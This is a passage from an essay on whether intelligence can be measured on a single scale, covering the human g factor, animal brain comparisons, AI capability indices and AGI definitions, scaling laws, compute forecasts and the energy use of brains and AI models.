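No single scale would be needed to say that a machine exceeded people at every kind of thinking that matters. Similarly, a person who is both taller and heavier than another is bigger, even though height and weight have no common unit. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a test of this kind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. They divide those abilities into ten: perception, generation of speech and other output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, awareness of one's own thinking, planning and self-control, problem solving, and social understanding.

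Under their proposal, testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the percentage of people the system beats at each ability. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities would match almost anyone in the sample at everything on the test. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample covers the full extent of human ability, so such a result would need further scrutiny. The method also provides no overall rating for a machine that beats nearly everyone at nine abilities and nobody at the tenth.

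Kelly had anticipated this reply and predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better". He argued that machines as a class have beaten people at running, lifting and cutting, but that after two hundred years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He put this down to trade-offs, because a device that does everything does each task less well than a specialised one, and he saw no reason why minds should be different.

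The trade-off holds when resources are fixed, but machines can use more resources than a brain can. A data centre can hold many specialised programs and send each problem to the one that suits it, and Burnell and colleagues would assess such a combination as one system. That system only has to outperform people, not the best specialised program at each task, and according to Kelly, people are not general-purpose thinkers either. His industrial example also shows that machines can transform the world without any single machine doing everything. Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence. He thought a singularity highly unlikely but not impossible.

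### The general factor in people

The best evidence for a single scale comes from mental tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one test tend to score well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, influences performance on all of them. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many countries and with many sets of tests.

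They measure the factor's importance by how much of the variance, or spread in people's scores, it accounts for. Suppose that someone takes k tests and that every pair of tests has the same correlation r, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The largest share of the variance that one combined score can capture is then

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.45, this comes to (1 + 9 × 0.45) ÷ 10, or about 51 per cent. With ten unrelated tests it would be 10 per cent. In real sets of tests the figure is typically between 40 and 60 per cent. One number can therefore help a lot in predicting how a person will do on an unfamiliar test, but it leaves about half of the differences between people unexplained.

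The pattern could have more than one cause. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) showed that it would also appear if each test drew on a random sample from many small, independent mental components, because any two tests would share some of them. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas and colleagues (2006) produced it with a model in which abilities start out separate and help each other grow, as a good memory helps a child learn words. In either case, people would differ along something like a single scale even though their brains contained no single quantity of intelligence.

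The factor also describes only how people differ, not what they have in common. If every adult recognised faces equally well, a face test would not correlate with any other test and would contribute nothing to *g*, but a machine that could not recognise a face would still lack an important human ability. Brain size is a poor guide to anyone's place on the scale. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig and colleagues, 2015) combined 88 studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and test scores. Volume would then account for about 6 per cent of the differences in scores (0.24 squared).

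### Animals and people

Kelly's challenge to put the animals in order has a partial answer. *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean and colleagues, 2014) tested 36 species on two simple problems. In one, an animal had to reach food inside a transparent cylinder by going round to the open end instead of bumping into the front. Species with larger brains generally did better, and absolute brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to the body. This is evidence that some abilities increase with brain size across very different animals, though two tests of self-control are a narrow basis for a scale of intelligence.

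The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a more exact way to compare brains, which is to dissolve brain tissue into a uniform soup, count the cell nuclei in a small sample and multiply up. In *The human brain in numbers* (2009) she reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Rodent neurons get larger as rodent brains get bigger, while primate neurons stay about the same size, so primates fit far more of them into a given space. By her estimate, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. She concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain and that its number of cells is not exceptional.

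This supports the idea that people differ from monkeys by having more of the same brain tissue, but neuron counts don't rank animals neatly by intelligence. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex, compared with about 16 billion in people. Counting only cortical neurons puts people above elephants but perhaps below pilot whales, for which Mortensen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated about 37 billion. If that estimate is right, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than they seem or the arrangement of neurons matters as well as their number.

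In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that human brains can take in, hold and process more information than those of other animals, and that this general increase explains language, mathematics and other human abilities. On their view, evolution did not have to add a special mechanism for each one. Animals show simpler versions of many of these abilities, such as judging quantities and remembering sequences.

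In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. Animals can learn that two things look alike, they wrote, but only people reason about relations between relations. In one test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects and has to choose another identical pair, such as two cups, over a pair that doesn't match. The objects in the choices are new, so the correct pair shares only the relation "same" with the example. Some pigeons and baboons appear to pass when the displays contain many objects. But their success falls as the number of objects shrinks, which suggested to Penn and his colleagues that the animals were responding to how varied the display looked.

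The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2022), in *Symbols and mental programs*, likewise propose that only people have an inner language of symbols, which lets them compress a pattern into a short description, such as "four equal sides and four right angles" for a square. Members of the same group had shown people and baboons six four-sided shapes, one of which differed from the rest. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* that people found the odd one much more easily when the other shapes were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. This held for French preschool children and for Namibian adults with little schooling. Baboons that had learned to pick out the odd picture showed no such advantage.

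The experiments are good evidence that people do something baboons do not, but they don't rule out Cantlon and Piantadosi's explanation. To compare two pairs of objects, an animal must keep four objects and two relations in mind at once. If it can hold only three things, it will fail every time, and a modest increase in capacity would make the task possible. A difference in degree inside the brain could therefore look like a difference in kind in behaviour. But the extra capacity might also be useless without the right internal symbols, so that a baboon with a larger brain would still fail. We can't test this by enlarging a baboon's brain. If there is a single scale of capacity, ability probably rises along it in steps, and knowing that a system has three times the capacity of a human brain would tell us little about what the next step would be.

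### One number for machines

The claim that intelligence lies on one scale is easier to test with machines than with people, because researchers can compare AI models on thousands of identical questions. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines the results of 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of general capability. A simple average would be misleading, because no model has taken all the tests and new models soon get nearly everything right on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, solves this by placing models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale.

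The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them as follows:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet devised, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model at 150,

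1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 0.72

or 72 per cent. A set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59 per cent there. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best fit the known scores. Nobody decides by hand how much each benchmark counts.

Epoch AI's index fixes its units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the index can't show that one model is twice as capable as another. Kelly found no evidence that AI was doubling in intelligence at regular intervals, and he quoted a letter in which Kurzweil admitted that each further level of ability takes an exponential increase in effort. But on a scale like Epoch AI's, a doubling of intelligence has no meaning, and steady growth in points could correspond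 to either slow or explosive growth in what models can accomplish.

The index also gives a range of uncertainty for each model. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8), and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9). The ranges overlap so much that their order could easily be reversed.

A single number summarises a language model's abilities surprisingly well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one factor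 accounts for about half the variance in a larger collection of scores, though a program had to estimate many that were missing.

These figures exaggerate how closely the abilities are connected. If a school gave reading and running tests to children aged five to fifteen, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at both. Similarly, some AI benchmarks cover models from 2019 to the latest ones, and Epoch AI points out that models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A correlation among models released in the same few months would be better evidence of a general ability. The choice of tests matters too. *ADELE technical blog*, a critique of such studies, notes that one analysis of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. It argues that psychologists needed decades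 to assemble a broad enough range of tests for people, and that nobody has yet done the same for AI.

Besides general capability, Epoch AI's analysis found a second, weaker pattern of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the pattern "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming, but this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

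Epoch AI offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. Models may have one underlying ability, so improving it makes them better at everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve separately because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in either case. Claudiness is slight evidence for separate abilities, as is companies' spending on training material for particular industries. If abilities are separate, models can still keep improving at everything, but developers have to pay for each improvement.

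### Uneven profiles

An index of AI models also leaves out people, who are hard to place on the same scale. Most adults solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have done well on GPQA and badly on the puzzles. Giving the person and the model one score each can't account for both results, because the person's score would have to be both higher and lower than the model's.

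Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, therefore started from human abilities. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. Following a leading theory of human intelligence, they divide that ability into ten parts worth ten points each, so AGI would score 100. The paper gives these results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

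| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. It could work with a long document it was given, but it did not learn from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. The comparison is reasonable for work that takes weeks, where having no memory of the previous day is a serious handicap, but less so for a single proof or program. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it shows where a machine falls short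 of that level but not how far it may exceed it. In August 2026, the project's page still gave scores for only these two models. Burnell and colleagues illustrated their own ten abilities with three invented systems.

The profiles depend on the tests as well as the machines. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that six models from 2024 scored between 139 and 150 for working memory on a standard adult intelligence test, where the average person scores 100. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored 150, better than 99.9 per cent of people. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only two points out of ten for working memory, because their definition also covers images, sounds and video. People who are good at repeating and rearranging letters and numbers tend to have good memories in other ways, so the task is a useful test for them,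 but a high score doesn't show the same about a machine that has the whole sequence of text in front of it.

Any total also depends on how much each ability counts. The example below gives three imaginary systems marks out of ten. One column counts all three abilities equally, while the other counts memory for half and the remaining two for a quarter each.

| System | Knowledge | Reasoning | Storing memories | Equal weights | Memory counts for half |
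|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 | 4.75 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8.3 | 7.75 |

A beats B when the weights are equal, but B beats A once memory's share of the weight passes about 38 per cent. No fact about A or B shows which weights are right, because that depends on what someone wants the system to do. But C beats both whatever the weights, because it is better at everything. Similarly, GPT-5 at least equals GPT-4 on all ten abilities and is ahead on seven, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

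Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one possible choice and that a total can mislead. A system could score 90 and still have no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same complaint about counting memory as one item on a checklist. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strengths hide weaknesses, and rescores the models with other kinds of average. Multiplying the ten marks together and taking the tenth root, instead of adding them, gives GPT-5 an overall score of zero because its mark for memory is zero.

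Newer models are still uneven. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, 72.6 per cent on operating a computer and 41.4 per cent on automating office work with many steps. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because one test may be harder than another. Comparing a model with people is more informative, and ARC-AGI-3 allows this by putting the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of its games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, which remove its record of its own reasoning after every move. When it could keep that record, it scored 99.9 per cent and needed fewer moves than a typical human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

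The 37-point difference came entirely from the conditions, which slightly supports Chollet's view that intelligence depends on the situation. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a system together with its built-in tools, though they admit this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. People also keep their memories between moves, so the higher score may be fairer for comparing a model with a person, though the lower score is fairer for comparing models with each other. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 replied that its closed, predictable games do not capture the complexity of the real world.

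## 2020 to 2026: What more computing power achieved and what energy it took

Engineers can build the same kind of language model in many sizes, whereas nobody can enlarge a baboon's brain to see what it would then understand. A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that play roughly the role of synapses. During training, a computer compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable next time. Developers choose how many parameters a model has and how much text it is trained on, so they can measure what extra computation achieves.

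### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. They rated each model by its loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 5 per cent gives a loss of about 3, and a probability of 100 per cent gives a loss of zero.

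The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the computation by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. When the computation was well spent, the loss was proportional to the computation raised to the power of −0.050. For a model with a loss of 3, ten times as much computation gives

10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89

3 × 0.89 ≈ 2.7

A loss of 2.7 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 7 per cent instead of 5. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much computation. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so developers could estimate how well a large model would predict text before they paid to train it.

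Kaplan and colleagues also varied the models' proportions, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide, and the loss changed by only a few per cent. Within this one family of designs, the amount of computation mattered far more than the arrangement of the parts. This is good evidence for a limited version of the computing-power claim.

They were wrong about how to divide extra computation between parameters and text. For ten times the computation, they recommended about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, compared with 280 billion in an earlier model, Gopher, and trained on four times as much text.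 Although both models used the same amount of computation, Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, including a large set of exam questions on which it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The formula in the Chinchilla work has three terms:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the results. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. E never shrinks, because nobody can predict every word that another person will write. The result suggests about 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimizes the loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text than that because smaller models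 cost less to run.

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why the loss should follow a power law at all. Like Kurzweil's price curves, scaling laws are a pattern with no accepted explanation, so nobody can say where they should stop holding.

### Why lower error is not the same as ability

Most tokens in a text are easy to guess, so an average over all of them can hide errors on the few that matter. In a worked calculation, a model may predict every ordinary word correctly but get the final digit wrong, which would make its answer useless despite a low loss.

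Long tasks have the opposite effect and can turn a small improvement at each step into a large improvement overall. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes the task in about 0.6 per cent of attempts (0.95^100). At 99 per cent per step, it finishes about 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent, about 90 per cent. Anyone who counted only completed tasks would see an ability appear suddenly, although the model had improved steadily.

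Forecasting particular abilities from scaling laws has proved difficult. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve reliably with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes tasks on which performance jumped, showed no trend or got worse before it got better. Changing the text used to train the models or to measure their loss could also change the pattern.

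*Small-Scale Experiments* nevertheless reports that models with equal prediction error tend to have the same abilities, even ones nobody could have foreseen. Prediction error may therefore be a fair guide to which of two similar models is better overall, but a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do. Forecasting when machines will do a particular job requires knowing what future models will be able to do.

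### A training run and a human lifetime

Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed makes it possible to compare a training run with the computing a person does while growing up. Thirty years last about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 s ≈ 10^24 FLOP

By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 20 such lifetimes. GPT-4 could state more facts than any person, but it scored zero for reasoning about new problems and for storing memories when measured on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues later devised. If the brain's computation is as low as those lifetimes assume, a lifetime's worth was not enough to produce human abilities with the methods of 2023. If the brain instead performs 10^17 FLOP/s, GPT-4's training used only a fifth of a lifetime's computation, and at Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 it used a fifty-thousandth. A child also starts with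 a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a model starts with random parameters.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons like this one in 2020 to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford it. Her estimates of the computation, which she called biological anchors, ranged from what a human brain performs in one lifetime to what all animal brains performed throughout evolution, more than 10^40 FLOP.

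Her more central estimates assumed a network about as powerful as the brain and asked how many examples it would need to learn from. They also depended on how long the network must work before it finds out whether it did well. With a brain of 10^15 FLOP/s and 10^13 examples, the round number that Yudkowsky used when he criticised the method, the totals are

1 second per example: 10^15 × 1 × 10^13 = 10^28 FLOP

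1 hour per example: 10^15 × 3,600 × 10^13 ≈ 4 × 10^31 FLOP

1 year per example: 10^15 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^35 FLOP

The first line applies if machines can learn long projects by practising short steps, and the last might apply if they have to learn from whole projects. Cotra gave each estimate a weight and combined them. According to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on her study, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

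Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the method. He wrote that the date depends on the computing power available, people's knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power a mind needs at each level of that knowledge. Only the first can be charted reliably, and ignorance of any one is enough to spoil the forecast.

Yudkowsky illustrated the mistake with the brain's energy use. Nobody would predict that machines will think as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for that, and he argued that they use computation just as differently. He also argued that estimates based on today's methods will usually put the requirement too high and the date too late, because people keep finding methods that need less computation and rarely forget them.

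This objection is strong against using a biological quantity as the best guess, but weaker against using one as a rough upper limit, which is how some defenders of Cotra's work understood it. If a known method would probably work with a given amount of computation, discovering a better one can only bring the date forward.

### How Cotra's forecast has fared

By 2026 her median looked too late to many people who follow AI closely. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to an underestimate of how quickly methods would improve. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing fairly well. But they expected better methods to make each operation about 30 per cent more useful every year, while Epoch AI's later data suggested about 200 per cent. Cotra had relied mainly on a study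 of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and had assumed slower progress for harder tasks. She had acknowledged spending less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Effective computation combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. The two forecasters had expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year, and by the later data it grew 10.7 times. If it has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, the difference is large:

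12 ÷ log10(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log10(10.7) ≈ 12 years

When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's version, which also lets AI speed up AI research, it gave a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the basic approach was sound. The result shows that the forecast was very sensitive to a number that few people had studied, but it can't confirm the biological estimates, because nobody will know how much computation transformative AI takes until somebody has trained it. Agreement between the corrected date and current opinion is weak support for them, since many of the people who hold that opinion have read the same growth figures.

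Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to make the calculation obsolete. One example he gave was the mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token, though he did not expect it to succeed. It has since become common in large models, but the gain was modest, about a factor of two by one estimate. Astral Codex Ten finds no discovery since 2020 large enough to make measuring progress in FLOP pointless. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error, at least for the growth rates, but so far he has been less right about its cause.

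### More computation or better methods

The 200 per cent figure is in dispute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and added a term for time to the scaling law. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that amounts to a gain in efficiency of about 22,000-fold. Over the same period, the computation developers used grew about a million-fold.

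Multiplying the two gives 22-billion-fold growth in effective computation. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is measured by its logarithm, and more computation accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth. A second method attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in prediction to more computation and 5 to 40 per cent to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues cautioned that they had extrapolated the 22,000-fold gain from a trend rather than observed it directly, and that some new methods might work only in large models.

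Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that possibility by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most single improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

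The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Its predecessor, the LSTM, reads a text token by token and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can compare tokens across a passage. In the experiments, the transformer's lead rose from about 8 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extending the trend to 2023 budgets gave a lead of 352 times. Adding the Chinchilla rule and the smaller improvements brought the total to about 3,360 times, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000. The extrapolation is long, because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

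If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the credit cannot be divided cleanly between better methods and more computing power. The transformer was a better method, but most of its benefit came only when developers also bought more computing power. A laboratory that kept its 2012 budget would have become perhaps 20 times more efficient from a decade of ideas, not thousands of times. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with mixtures of experts becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so the measured rate is zero.

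Better training text may also account for gains that people had credited to better algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares model designs and text collections from 2019 with those of 2025. The older collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer ones draw on the whole web, with trained programs selecting the most useful pages. The essay says a naive reading of the comparison is that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise says "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer, and warns that different assumptions can change some estimates nearly tenfold.

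Higher estimates usually count something more than prediction error. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a best guess that methods improve by a factor of 6.3 a year, including techniques applied after the main training. With computation growing by a factor of 4.5 a year, methods would account for about 55 per cent of progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training computation so far. It therefore measures how fast later models can catch up, and these may learn from a stronger model whose training the figure leaves out.

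| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | Expected progress towards transformative AI | About 1.3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements, extended to large models | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Computation for a given loss | 2.8 times |
| *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* | All software, including later training | 6.3 times |
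| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of ability | About 60 times |

Estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that of three well-known estimates of roughly three- or fourfold yearly improvement, two concern the efficiency of training a model and the third concerns the efficiency of running one. It attributes most of the third improvement to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

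### Two cases where the largest training run did not win

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 was much better at mathematics and programming. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI kept using the same base model, GPT-4o, for its leading systems up to the GPT-5 series. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. For 18 months, according to SemiAnalysis, the gains came from the stages after that, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good result.

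GPT-5 is therefore evidence against ranking models by the size of their training runs, but not against the importance of computing power in general. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power, and a model that reasons at length uses more of it for every answer. Developers also use computing power for experiments and for models they never release. Final training runs account for only a minority of their spending on research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

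GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an even clearer case, because the model stayed the same. A change in the surrounding software raised its score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent without further training. The claim that intelligence is only a matter of computing power cannot explain this difference unless one counts the computation during play as well as in training, and also considers what the system can remember.

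### What a person and a model learn from

People need far less text than models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in 20 years. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and in the text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a token averaged about 0.7 words:

1.4 × 10^12 tokens × 0.7 ≈ 10^12 words

10^12 ÷ 2.2 × 10^8 ≈ 4,500

Chinchilla was therefore trained on about as many words as 4,500 people encounter while growing up, and later models on several times more. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, notes that one definition of intelligence is how little data someone needs to become competent in a new field. He doubts that models have improved much by this measure and thinks developers have mainly broadened and improved the training data.

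Comparing words alone leaves out what people see. Moravec estimated that the retina makes about ten million detections a second. Over 20 years of waking life, one eye would make about 4 × 10^15 detections, or 3,000 times the number of tokens Chinchilla was trained on. But detecting an edge is worth much less than a word, and most of what people see each day repeats what they saw the day before. People who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason well, so visual input can't be the main reason that people need so few words.

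Size may partly explain why models need so much more text than people do. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with less text, and the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as Chinchilla has parameters. Evolution has also given people brains that are ready to learn language. But a model learns dozens of languages and much of medicine, law and programming from its trillion words, which no person does in 20 years. The gap in data is therefore smaller when we count everything a model learns than when we count any one subject.

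The gap matters most where examples are scarce. The web holds billions of pages of prose, but few complete records of how someone ran a factory or a research project for a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects that a shortage of such records would delay AI in speeding up its own development, but not stop it.

### The energy record

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. Two months earlier, Altman had put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining how OpenAI had calculated it. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so a brain running at 20 watts uses as much energy as the Gemini prompt in about 43 seconds and as much as the ChatGPT query in about 61. Both figures leave out training, and a median gives little indication of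 how much energy the longest requests use.

A long agent task, in which a model works through many steps on its own, can take thousands of times as many tokens as a short answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and processes a million tokens, on chips that do 10^12 operations per joule, this gives

2 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 10^6 tokens = 2 × 10^17 FLOP

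2 × 10^17 FLOP ÷ 10^12 FLOP per joule = 2 × 10^5 J ≈ 56 watt-hours

Chips often run well below that efficiency when they produce text. At a tenth of it, the task would take about 560 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 28 hours. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and a larger model or a longer task would raise them in proportion.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, according to a commonly quoted estimate. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 310,000 megawatt-hours. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the computation in a training run grew by about 1,600 times and the energy by about 240 times. More efficient chips offset some of the growth, but computation per megawatt-hour rose only about sevenfold.

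The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres of all kinds had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and it expected them to use about 945 by 2030. AI accounted for a minority of the 2024 figure. Eight billion human brains at 20 watts each use about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year, so data centres used about three-tenths as much energy in 2024 as all human brains.

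A model that uses 560 watt-hours on a one-hour task draws an average of 560 watts, far less than the power required under Stiefel and Coggan's equation. That much electricity is clearly available, but whether the model can do the equivalent of a person's work with it is a separate question.

Engineers are also trying to copy the brain's energy efficiency. *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (Riaz, September 2026) describes neuromorphic chips, which keep memory close to processing and compute only when something changes. Such cameras respond only to the parts of a scene that move, and some already track debris in space. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside graphics processors in specialised jobs rather than replace them, so they are unlikely to change the energy use of large language models soon.

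### Twenty years of food

In 2026 Altman answered complaints about the energy used to train AI by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". He said it takes about 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, described the remark as equating human intelligence with machine intelligence.

The arithmetic is simple. Twenty years last about 175,000 hours:

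100 W for the whole body × 175,000 h = 17.5 megawatt-hours

20 W for the brain × 175,000 h = 3.5 megawatt-hours

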